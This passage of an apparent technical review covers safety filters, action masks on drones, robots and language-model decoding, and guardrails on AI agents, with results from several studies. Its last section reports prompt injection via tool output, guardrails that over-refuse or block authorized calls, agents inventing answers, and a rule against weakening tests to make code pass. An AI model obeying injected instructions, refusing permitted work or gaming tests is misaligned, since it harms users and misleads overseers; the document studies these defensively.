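The filter accepts an action if h one second later is predicted to be at least 80% of its current value. The constant α, in seconds, sets how much the closing speed lowers h. Suppose a drone is 300 metres behind another and catching up at 20 metres per second. With α at 5, h is 50,000 now and would be 40,400 after one more second at that speed, which the filter accepts. With α at 10, h would fall from 20,000 to 12,400, so the drone has to slow down. With α at 20, h is already −40,000, and the filter treats the pair as unsafe although they are 10 seconds away from a near-collision.

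A large α therefore makes the filter intervene in encounters that the policy might have resolved by itself. Zongo and Wei report that safety got worse as α increased. They write that the filter performed worse than no filter when α was 20, but their caption for the corresponding graph describes near-collisions only as approaching the unfiltered level. This is at most weak evidence that a filter can increase the harm it targets, and it comes from one extreme setting.

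Observation filtering did much better when positioning was faulty. The table gives near-collisions per episode, with 100 episodes for each setting.

| Degradation R | Original inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sound positioning) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

When positioning was sound, however, the correction gave the policy a false picture of the traffic, and near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. The net effect therefore depends on how often positioning fails. If R is 0.5 whenever it fails, the correction prevents 0.30 near-collisions in each degraded episode and adds 0.06 in each sound one. A correction that is always on then reduces the total only if positioning fails in more than one episode in six. This threshold does not apply if the drone can detect the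 fault and switch the correction on only when needed.

Zongo and Wei explain the difference between the two methods by how far ahead each looks. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. The action filter looked one second ahead and could interrupt such a sequence because one step looked dangerous. With corrected inputs, the policy kept the sequences intact and started them earlier.

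This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it because the two methods also differed in how cautious they made the drones. At the setting in the table, the correction could make two drones appear up to 84 metres closer along each axis than reported, and the average minimum distance between drones rose from 250 to 375 metres. Some of the benefit may come simply from the drones keeping further apart. The researchers acknowledge that earlier and more frequent braking can lengthen flights, but they did not measure by how much, so the study's evidence is almost entirely about safety rather than performance.

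The filter was also simple. Its hand-written rule considered only distance and closing speed. The filter had three actions to choose from, and the policy had never trained with it. Zongo and Wei cite other work in which training a filter and a policy together gave good results. They also note that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee, which regulators may require and corrected inputs cannot provide. But the guarantee is that the rule holds in the filter's model, and in these tests satisfying the rule did little to prevent near-collisions.

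### Cases in which filtering greatly improved safety

A filter applied only after training worked well on a robot guide dog. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, trained a four-legged robot to lead a person who holds a rigid harness. The person gives directions such as "turn left", and the robot chooses among ten actions, including stopping, turning and stepping sideways.

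The block is an action mask. For each action, it predicts where the robot and its user will be one step later and draws an outline around their current and predicted positions. If a laser scanner detects an obstacle inside the outline, the mask removes that action. The outline includes the user because the robot can pass an obstacle safely and still lead the user into it.

The researchers tested the robot in simulated buildings, with ideal sensors and with noisy ones. In some training runs, they used a milder mask that made unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out.

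| Arrangement | Share of episodes without a collision, ideal sensors | Share of episodes without a collision, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Full mask in tests only | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Full mask in tests, best mild mask in training | 0.96 | 0.84 |

With ideal sensors, the post-hoc mask reduced the average number of collisions per episode from 8.2 to 1.4. With noisy sensors, it reduced the average only from 3.96 to 3.16. Adding the best mild mask during training reduced the averages further, to 0.04 with ideal sensors and 1.48 with noisy ones.

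Training with a mask did not always help. With noisy sensors, one version of the mild mask led to 4.12 collisions per episode, slightly more than with no mask. When the researchers used the full mask throughout training, learning failed to converge, probably because the robot could not explore enough. Retraining with a block in place may therefore produce a worse policy than keeping the old one.

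Small differences in these results may be due to chance. The unmasked policy collided less often when its sensors were noisy than when they were ideal, which is hard to explain otherwise, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between training runs. A rise from 0.32 to 0.92 is much less likely to be chance. But the figures measure only collisions, so a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. The comparison does not include how far each version led its user.

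The physical tests give some reassurance, since the robot led a blindfolded sighted volunteer along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision. However, its policy had trained with a mild mask, so the walks do not test a mask added after training. Kim and colleagues also report that the mask can fail even in simulation, because the laser scanner has blind spots.

Several differences may explain why a one-step check helped the guide robot and not the delivery drones. The robot could stop safely in a corridor or step sideways, whereas the drones could not fly slower than 7.5 metres per second or leave their routes. The robot's obstacles were mostly stationary, but each drone had to coordinate with others that were also changing speed. The robot's mask let the policy choose a substitute for a blocked action, while the drones' filter chose the substitute itself. No experiment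 has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is also favourable to filters, although it tests something different. They trained five learning algorithms, with ten runs each, to balance a pendulum and stabilize a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. They compared agents trained without a block with agents trained under replacement, projection or masking.

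None of the blocked agents broke a safety limit in either task. In the drone task, three of the five algorithms broke the limits almost constantly and performed badly when unblocked. With the TD3 algorithm, for example, the unblocked agent's average reward was −0.90, while every blocked version scored between −0.26 and −0.16 (closer to zero is better). Blocking improved both safety and performance for these three algorithms, presumably because the agents learned more when they stayed in control of the drone.

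A fourth algorithm, a version of PPO with a fixed list of actions, learned to stay within the limits without a block and earned a reward of −0.11. Of its eleven blocked versions, one matched this score and ten did worse, with the lowest at −0.44. Blocking therefore usually lowered the reward when the agent was already safe, and there were no violations for it to prevent.

Replacing a forbidden action with a random safe one gave better results on average than projecting it onto the nearest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection often left the drone with few safe actions at the next step, because the nearest safe action tends to lie at the edge of what is safe. Several such corrections in a row left the drone very little room to manoeuvre. Making the smallest possible change at each step can therefore be a poor policy over several steps, as it was for the chattering drone.

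All the blocked agents in this benchmark had trained with their blocks, so it does not show what happens when a developer adds a block later. The absence of violations is also less impressive because the simulated disturbances came from the same bounded range that the researchers had used to construct the safety checks, and both systems were simple enough for them to calculate a set of safe states. The benchmark confirms that the guarantee holds when its assumptions do, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold for a machine outdoors.

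### Policies that depend on a filter or mask

Training a policy to work with its filter can make it perform badly without the filter. In drone simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the policy with the best filtered return saw that return fall from 214.1 to 31.2 when they removed the filter. This was a loss of about 85%, compared with about 10% for a policy trained without the filter when they added it.

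The policy had learned to fly the drone with a filter that kept its dangerous commands from taking effect. It could propose an extreme thrust, and the filter would turn it into a moderate one that worked well. Without the filter, the drone carried out the extreme thrust. Because quite different proposals can lead to the same executed action, training does little to discourage extreme proposals unless the developers penalize them.

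A larger penalty for corrections reduced the dependence on the filter. With the penalty ten times as large, the average return was 210.7 whether the filter was on or off. But flights became much less consistent when the filter was off, with the standard deviation rising from 14 to 50 points. With a penalty a hundred times as large, flights were more consistent, but the average return was only about 202 either way.

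Every policy, even these, broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. A test that measured only the return would have shown the same result with or without the filter, and a developer might have concluded that the filter was no longer necessary.

Wu and colleagues accept that the policy depends on the filter it trained with. They keep that filter in deployment because the policy has learned strategies that avoid its unnecessary corrections. This makes the filter a permanent part of the controller, and if it fails, the policy has to act in conditions it never trained for.

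*CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot stayed safe without a filter after training in simulation with both a filter and rewards that encouraged the policy to choose safe actions itself. The goal was to avoid a run-time filter, because humanoids have limited computing power and noisy sensors. The result shows that a policy trained with a filter need not depend on it, but removing the filter also removes a separate check on the policy's mistakes.

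Action masks can create a similar dependence. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied this in two computer games. In Craftax, the agent has 43 possible actions and gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. In MiniHack, it navigates corridors and doors. The masks removed actions that would be pointless or disastrous in the current state, such as trying to descend where there was no staircase.

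The strongest type of agent scored 45.6 in Craftax with the mask and −0.9 after the researchers removed it. In the MiniHack task, scores fell from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. These are losses of performance, and the study does not separately record how much harm the agents did.

The cause is missing feedback during training. An agent that can never try to descend where there is no staircase never sees such an attempt fail, so it has no reason to learn when descending is possible. The researchers compared the network's internal representations of states where an action was possible with those of states where it was not. After training with a mask, the correlation between the two stayed around 0.8 or higher. The agent had learned which of the possible actions was best, but relied on the mask to determine which actions were possible.

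Training without a mask avoids this dependence but causes a different problem. Early in the game there are few staircases, so the agent is repeatedly penalized for trying to descend. Because the network shares parameters across all states, the agent also becomes less likely to descend when it reaches a staircase. In Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames of play. The agent eventually recovered and scored 43.9, but the delay used up much of its training.

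Zabounidis and colleagues found a way to keep most of the mask's benefit. They trained the network, with the mask still in place, to predict which actions the mask would permit. When they replaced the mask with the network's predictions, the agent scored 43.2. The method requires correct information about every action during training, which a game or simulator can easily supply. The researchers expect it to be most useful for robots that move from a simulator to the physical world, where that information may be hard to get or unavailable.

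## Experiments with blocked words in language models

Developers also put action masks on language models, whose actions are *tokens* (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one and adds it to the text. In *constrained decoding*, a developer makes the text follow a rule by masking the forbidden tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

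Blocking words with a mask is mainly used to make a model's output readable by other software. For instance, if a program expects data in JSON format, the mask can require the text to open with a brace or bracket. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that such masks are widely used commercially, including in OpenAI's API.

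Developers usually block words in a language model post hoc, for a particular task. These blocks are easy to study because researchers can run the model on the same task thousands of times with and without them, and automatic tests can check whether the code it writes works.

### How a mask changes the choice among permitted texts

Suppose a model begins 90% of its texts with A and 10% with B. It reaches a permitted ending in 1% of the texts that begin with A and 90% of those that begin with B. Without a mask, 0.9% of all its texts are permitted and begin with A, and 9% are permitted and begin with B, so 91% of the permitted texts begin with B.

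The mask allows both openings because both can lead to a permitted ending, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time and B only 10%. After A, the mask removes every token that would break the rule, forcing the model into one of the permitted endings, which it would otherwise have reached once in a hundred attempts.

| Opening | Model's probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Share of the model's own permitted texts | Share under the mask |
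|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 91% | 10% |

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified this bias and gave it a formal definition. To reproduce the model's own distribution over permitted texts, each token w must have a probability proportional to

P(w | text so far) × c(text so far, w)

Here P is the model's ordinary probability, and c is the chance that the model, without a mask, would continue from w to a permitted ending. A mask replaces c with 1 if any permitted ending exists and with 0 if none does. In the example, it replaces both 0.01 and 0.9 with 1.

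Such a mask is a least-restrictive filter, since it removes a token only when no permitted ending could follow. But the model was not trained with the mask, so it may still choose poorly among the permitted texts.

Park and colleagues illustrate how blocking words can make a model follow instructions less often. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then added a mask that permitted only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. Half of the strings beginning with 1 also end in 1, but the model complied only 30% of the time, because whenever it began with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000.

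A simple way to avoid the bias is *rejection sampling*, in which the developer lets the model write complete texts and discards those that break the rule. In the A-and-B example, about one text in ten would pass. With a strict rule, the model might have to write millions of texts to produce one that passes.

### How large the bias is, and what it costs to correct

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking is exact only if every token it allows has the same chance of leading to a permitted ending. They measure the bias by *total variation distance*, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with nothing in common. For the model Qwen3-8B and a rule that permits only short strings of balanced brackets, the distance was 0.996. For several small JSON formats, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

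The bracket result is extreme because the unmasked model would write a permitted string only about once in ten million attempts. Its own distribution over permitted strings therefore describes its behaviour in a very rare case, which perhaps nobody would want to reproduce. The JSON figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

Nie and colleagues also prove that computing c exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Looking one token further ahead takes little computation but is unreliable. In one set of tests, it reduced the distance for brackets from 0.418 to 0.359 but increased it for a JSON format from 0.575 to 0.622.

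After the model generates each text, the method that Park and colleagues propose records how much probability the mask removed along the way and makes the openings that led to those removals less likely in later texts. The sampling converges to the exact distribution, but it can take thousands of samples to start converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

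*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the available methods by how far they back up after an error. A mask backs up to just before the forbidden token. Park and colleagues' method restarts the text from the beginning. A third method backs up part of the way, usually to a recent point where the model's prediction was uncertain, and so trades some accuracy for speed.

Two methods from 2026 instead estimate c in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues fit a small statistical model to 1,000 unmasked texts for each grammar. This model predicts c from information that the masking software already tracks, such as which brackets are still open. On 14 small grammars, the output's divergence from the language model's own distribution, by a standard measure, was four to five times smaller than with masking. The fastest version that used all this information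 took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for the method of Park and colleagues.

Dang and colleagues build a simplified copy of the language model for which they can compute c efficiently. They also address a second fault of ordinary masks, which let a model keep adding permitted tokens and never finish. For example, it might keep opening braces, each permitted because a closing brace could still follow. In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to write requests to other software within 128 tokens, and almost 5% of the masked JSON outputs did not satisfy the format. A stricter mask, which also removed tokens that left too little room to finish, reduced this to zero and took hardly any extra time.

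Correcting the bias as well modestly improved the results when the system developed several candidate texts in parallel. With 16 candidates, the share of correct requests rose from 69.7% to 71.6%. In a test of database queries, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight candidates but fell from 59.8% to 56.2% with one. The correction made generation three to ten times slower.

Park and colleagues likewise found no strong effect on whether the model solved its tasks. In one programming problem, their method produced 1,588 correct answers in 2,000 attempts, against 12 with the mask alone. In another, it produced 69, against 363 with the mask. There, the correction was still far from converging, and the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. A mask can therefore bias a model's outputs heavily while making them only slightly less useful, or even more useful.

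### A mask that rejects valid code

The rules in those examples were correct, but in practice a mask may also forbid acceptable texts. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied this over-blocking in seven language models, using type and syntax constraints. They call a constraint *complete* if it accepts every valid program and *sound* if it accepts only valid ones.

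The main experiment used TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler checks that each value has the right type, such as a number where the program needs a number. The mask, taken from earlier research, checked syntax and types as the model wrote. It was incomplete because it did not support some legal features of the language, such as the *forward reference*, in which a program uses a function that it defines further down.

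Six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote programs for 159 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. The strongest and weakest models also attempted 390 tasks from another benchmark, MBPP. Each model tried every task ten times with the mask and ten times without, at each of three levels of randomness. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its task, and a run that exceeded 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens counted as a failure. The table gives the HumanEval results at the lowest level of randomness, in per cent.

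| Model | Correct, no mask | Correct, mask | Compiles, no mask | Compiles, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

The unmasked model wrote more correct programs than the masked one in all 24 comparisons, which covered both benchmarks and all levels of randomness. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. Masking lowered the share of correct programs by ten percentage points for Qwen-2.5-32B, the strongest model.

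The mask was meant to prevent programs that do not compile, yet in four of the six rows fewer programs compiled with it than without it. One reason is that masked models sometimes ran out of time or tokens and left a program unfinished, which unmasked models almost never did. At the highest level of randomness, the mask did help some weaker models write code that compiles. For CodeLlama-34B, the share of programs that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share of correct programs did not rise.

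In one task, the mask led the model to write a program that had correct types and compiled but gave the wrong answer. The model had to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the mask, it called a function named isPalindrome and defined it below. The mask blocked that call because the function did not exist yet, but it allowed the letters "is" because other functions also begin with them. The masked model wrote "is" and completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a helper function that the program never calls.

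Like the delivery robot stopped at the kerb, the model had already taken the first step of a plan that needed the forbidden action, and it used the closest option still available. In other runs, the word isNaN caused the model to repeat the same text until it reached the limit. This is another example of distribution shift, because a program that begins so oddly is unlike the code in the training data.

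Forward references and the other unsupported features were fairly common. The mask's type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 unmasked programs by Gemma-2-2B that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its own finished programs. At low randomness, masked programs were significantly less probable than unmasked ones in 16% to 33% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The difference disappeared among tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without the mask.

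They attribute the loss of correctness mostly to runs that hit a limit. But only 3.5% of masked runs hit a limit for Qwen-2.5-32B, which can explain at most 3.5 of the ten points. The rest must come from other failures, including crashes in the masking software and programs like the one with isNaN.

### Fine-tuning the model to fit the mask

Biagiola and colleagues then *fine-tuned* (further trained) the strongest and weakest models on tasks where the mask's checker had rejected more than 90% of a model's programs. The model received a reward of 1 for each program that passed the checker and 0 for each that failed, whether or not the program worked.

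| Model and benchmark | Mask, before | Mask, after | No mask, before | No mask, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 32.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 44.9 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 48.5 |

For Qwen-2.5-32B, fine-tuning closed a little over half of the gap. On HumanEval, the fine-tuned model with the mask still scored 4.7 points lower than the original model without it. A developer who cares only about working code would do best to use neither the mask nor the fine-tuning.

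With Gemma-2-2B, the gap on HumanEval almost vanished, but only because the unmasked model got worse. The researchers suggest that the reward favoured programs that satisfy the checker without performing the intended task. Comparing only the two fine-tuned versions would have made the smaller gap look like a success.

The final tests covered both benchmarks in full, including the tasks used for fine-tuning, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. The models could not simply have memorized the correct answers, because the reward did not depend on them.

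### The effect of one forbidden space

The second experiment let the researchers vary how much the mask over-blocked. They used TOML, a simple format for configuration files in which most lines look like "name = value". Its grammar is small enough for a mask to be complete. Biagiola and colleagues compared this complete mask with four stricter versions, each of which forbade one optional feature:

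- comments, which are notes for human readers
- dotted keys, a shorthand that the writer can always spell out in another way
- all optional spaces
- only the optional space before an equals sign.

A model can still express the required data under any of these bans. Three models, including the newer Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, each attempted 100 tasks ten times. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference answer.

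| Mask | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete mask raised the smallest model's score by 54% in relative terms and the middle model's by 2.5%, but made no difference to the largest model's. These results match the number of errors there were to prevent. About 40% of the files the smallest model wrote without the mask were invalid, while the largest model made almost no syntax errors in the files it finished.

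These gains came from a complete mask, which still has the bias that Park and colleagues described because it does not account for how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. In this experiment, over-blocking did far more damage than that bias.

Blocking one optional space cut the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. In nearly all of those runs, the model reached the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens before finishing. Since 8.3% of its runs hit the time limit even when nothing was blocked, a higher limit might have reduced the drop.

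Masks that forbade more did not reliably do more harm. For two of the three models, banning only the space before "=" did more harm than banning all optional spaces. Banning comments or dotted keys did no harm. Comments and dotted keys are easy to leave out without changing the rest of the file, so they are close to what economists call separable, whereas the space before "=" can appear on almost every line.

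The way models split text into tokens may also matter. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can fall significantly when the units of a grammar do not line up with the model's tokens. If a model normally writes a space and an equals sign as one token, banning the space also blocks that token and forces the model to use one it rarely uses there. Biagiola and colleagues did not test this explanation.

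They recommend that designers who cannot have both soundness and completeness put soundness first, because only a sound mask guarantees that its output obeys the rule. They say designers should then reduce the over-blocking. Their results show how much harm a sound mask can do if designers skip this second step.

### Training under the mask

Fine-tuning that rewards only compliance does not reward a model for making its permitted text *useful*. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues tried to address this with *GrammarRL* (2026), a method that trains a model on texts it writes with the mask in place. They used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three tasks: translating English into *glosses* (written labels for the signs of American Sign Language), sorting scientific abstracts into subjects, and extracting the names of people, places and organizations from sentences.

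The method needs no correct answers. For each input, the model writes four candidate outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each in two ways. The *direct* reward is higher if the copy assigns the output a higher probability, given the input. The *reverse* reward is higher if the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. Training then makes candidates with above-average scores more likely.

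With both rewards, the trained models scored higher than the untrained ones under the same mask in all nine combinations of model and task. The average gain was 9.8 points on 0-to-100 scales. The largest gain was 22.8 points, for the smallest model's translations into glosses.

In one example from that task, the untrained model began a translation with "THE", which it rated 82% likely. The mask still allowed some glosses beginning with those letters, but not the plain English word, so the model had to finish with "THEREFORE-DESC", a continuation it rated almost impossible. The same thing happened later in the sentence. After training, the model started with a different word and avoided the problem.

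Training on either reward alone could give worse results than no training. Training the largest model on only the reverse reward lowered its score for extracting names from 75.2 to 59.7. Four of the 18 combinations with a single reward scored below the untrained model, though one of them did so by a tiny margin.

In the name-extraction task, the mask always permits an empty field. After training on the direct reward alone, the smallest model left empty 24% of the fields that should have held a name, up from 9% before training. The reverse reward nearly eliminated this fault, but the model then appears to have filled in names that were wrong or did not belong there. Training under a mask can therefore teach a model to rely on empty or evasive output that the mask always allows.

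Combining the two rewards was the safest choice, but some models scored higher with one reward alone. On name extraction, the largest model also did better without training when it used *beam search*, which keeps several partial texts as it generates and picks the most likely complete one. Beam search raised the untrained model's score to 85.7, while training with both rewards raised it only to 78.7.

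Each training run took roughly 5 to 18 hours on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Afterwards the model ran as fast as before, whereas beam search takes about three times as much computation for every text. But a developer who changes the grammar has to train the model again. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so their error margins reflect the choice of test examples but not the variation between training runs. They also did not test the models without a mask, so the gains show that training helps a masked model, but not whether the mask had made it worse.

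### Word bans as safety measures

These studies measure whether a model's output is correct, not whether it is harmful. They also used models with at most 80 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems. Still, the mechanism that turned isPalindrome into isNaN does not depend on why a word is banned. Suppose a developer forbids a medical chatbot to name a certain drug. The chatbot has written "Do not take this medicine with", and the forbidden name is by far the most likely next word. A mask would make it continue with something else, perhaps the name of another drug, and the patient would read a fluent warning about the wrong drug. Discarding the whole reply and asking for a new one would avoid this, because the chatbot could then begin differently. Replacing the whole answer with a refusal would also avoid it.

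For ordinary requests, discarding replies that break the rule often takes little extra computation. If 99% of a chatbot's replies already obey the rule, it needs about 1.01 attempts per reply on average. Masking also causes little bias in this case. Neither the rescaling in masking nor rejection sampling ever lowers the probability of a permitted text. So if the unblocked model obeys the rule with probability p, the output distributions of the two methods overlap by at least p, and the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 99%.

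But a safety block is meant for requests where a user asks for forbidden material and the model is inclined to provide it. For these requests, p may be close to zero, so the limit of 1 − p rules out almost nothing. An average over ordinary traffic would hide any effect the mask has on them.

The TypeScript results are also weaker evidence against blocking when the blocked action is dangerous. A compiler catches type errors anyway, so preventing them with a mask has little benefit, and almost any loss of correctness outweighs it. Deleting a customer's database is different because no later check can undo it. A developer might reasonably accept a ten-point fall in completed tasks to prevent that, provided the actions the model takes instead are not also dangerous. These experiments don't measure that danger, because they count unfinished and destructive programs equally as failures.

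A complete mask is harder to build for safety than for TOML, because TOML has a written specification that a mask can follow exactly and harmful text has none. A list of banned words will miss some harmful replies and block some harmless ones. Before banning a word, developers can at least count how often the model uses it in acceptable replies. A simple count would have shown this for the space before the equals sign.

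Correcting the masking bias is not a safety measure either. It brings a model closer to its own distribution over permitted texts, which is useful if the model is good at its task and the rule concerns only the format. If the model tends to give dangerous advice and the rule bans certain words, the permitted texts still include the same advice in other words, and an exactly corrected model would produce those texts in proportion to their original probabilities.

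## Guardrails and refusals in AI assistants and agents

A word ban acts on a model's output one token at a time. AI agents also make *tool calls*, which are requests for other software to act, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. A *guardrail* on an agent is a filter or monitor that inspects each proposed call before the software carries it out. It can allow the call, block it, or return feedback that the agent uses to choose again.

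Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, describe a typical guardrail, which reads the conversation, the agent's plan and the details of the tool call. If it finds a fault, such as a missing customer number, it returns a message explaining it, and the agent tries again. After two failed retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

The researchers tested this design on 580 simulated office tasks. Without the guardrail, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 tasks and failed 151. With it, the agent completed 30 of those 151 but failed 2 of the 429. Random variation between runs would have changed results in both directions, so it can't explain such a lopsided outcome. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and the same AI model generated the tasks, ran the guardrail and graded the results. The test suggests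 that checking every call need not disrupt an agent that is working well, but it provides little evidence about harm because the guardrail looked for clumsy calls, not dangerous ones.

### Silent blocks, explained blocks and requests to revise

An agent that receives a bare denial has to guess what was wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares bare denials with denials that include feedback, using five language models. Without feedback, agents often made the same call again. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 forbidden actions. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls while attempting 104. Across all five models, there were 983 blocked calls without feedback and 719 with it.

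Some denied calls become acceptable once the agent has met a requirement, such as asking the user to confirm. Agents that received feedback met the requirement for 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% without feedback. Feedback clearly reduced wasted attempts, but it may not have helped agents complete many more tasks. They completed 70.9% of tasks with feedback and 68.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

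Unlike a drone's policy, a language model can read an explanation of why a filter intervened and may adjust its next choices without retraining. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that agents rarely repeated a call after a warning, doing so only about 4% of the time even for the type of rule where repeats were most common. The warnings also led to extra work, with one model making about ten more tool calls per run than it did without enforcement.

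Whether an agent adjusts depends on its training. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests agents on questions that their search tool could not answer. With an ordinary tool, which returned irrelevant passages, the agents often invented an answer. When the tool instead refused and explained why, three agents mostly accepted the refusal. They declined to answer 84% of the questions, up from 24%, and wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%.

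Three other agents largely ignored the refusal. Search-R1, which was trained with a reward that never gave credit for "unknown", still answered 94% of the questions wrongly. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer only 3% of the time, or 17% with an added instruction in their prompt. An explanation is therefore not a reliable substitute for training, even with capable models.

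Asking the agent to revise a plan goes further than giving it an explanation, because the agent is told to drop the dangerous part and keep the rest. This matters most in a *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. The user's task is still legitimate, so refusing all of it stops the attack but also leaves the task undone.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called Tri-Guard to choose among letting the agent proceed, making it refuse, and asking it to revise. They compared it with TS-Guard, an earlier guardrail that classifies each step as safe or unsafe. The tests paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The table gives results, as percentages of test cases, for instructions hidden in a tool's output.

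| Agent | Attack succeeds: no guardrail | TS-Guard | Tri-Guard | User's task completed: no guardrail | TS-Guard | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 30.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.7 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 36.4 | 13.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 70.4 | 52.3 | 72.8 |

TS-Guard stopped nearly all the attacks, but every agent completed fewer of its users' tasks than it did without a guardrail. With Tri-Guard, every agent completed more. Slightly more attacks got through, and for GPT-5.1 the difference was about eight percentage points.

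The option to revise was not enough by itself. Sun and colleagues also tested the language model that Tri-Guard is built on, before its special training, with the same three options. It usually chose refusal, so the four agents completed 27% of users' tasks on average, compared with 73% after training.

Every case in the table contains an attack, so the results overstate the overall benefit of any guardrail that can handle attacks. In a separate test on harmless tasks, Tri-Guard made all four agents refuse more often. GPT-5.1's score on these tasks fell from 82 to 74 out of 100, while its score for completing harmful tasks fell from 22 to 14. The loss on harmless tasks was about as large as the reduction in harmful ones because this agent already refused most harmful requests. Tri-Guard's checks also raised the average time per step, measured with Qwen3-32B, from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

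### Lost work and new failures

Some guardrails cause most of their harm by delaying calls that the user has authorized. *TACT-Bench* (2026) covers six AI assistants and reports 1,242 harmless conversations with each of two guardrails and 1,242 with no defence. Tool-Guard intervened in 32 conversations, and every call it blocked was unauthorized. Policy-Guard intervened in 307 and delayed 175 authorized calls until the assistant had completed a step such as getting explicit confirmation, then let them pass.

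Policy-Guard also blocked 147 authorized calls that it never approved. These calls occurred in 101 conversations, and the task failed in 100 of them. Overall, 174 harmless tasks failed under Policy-Guard, compared with 91 with no defence. A developer who counted only interventions could not have told the useful delays from these failures.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tried to count every good and bad effect of a set of safety rules on a coding agent. Their method adds written rules to the text the agent reads and does not intercept anything, so it is closer to a refusal rule than to a filter. They derived 15 rules from 461 records of earlier failures. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug should repair the program and must not weaken the test that exposes the bug, unless the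 user wants the test changed.

They then ran Claude Code with the Claude Haiku 4.5 model on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task had several steps, one of which was a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Three human reviewers independently judged all 600 runs and usually agreed, but they could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced them.

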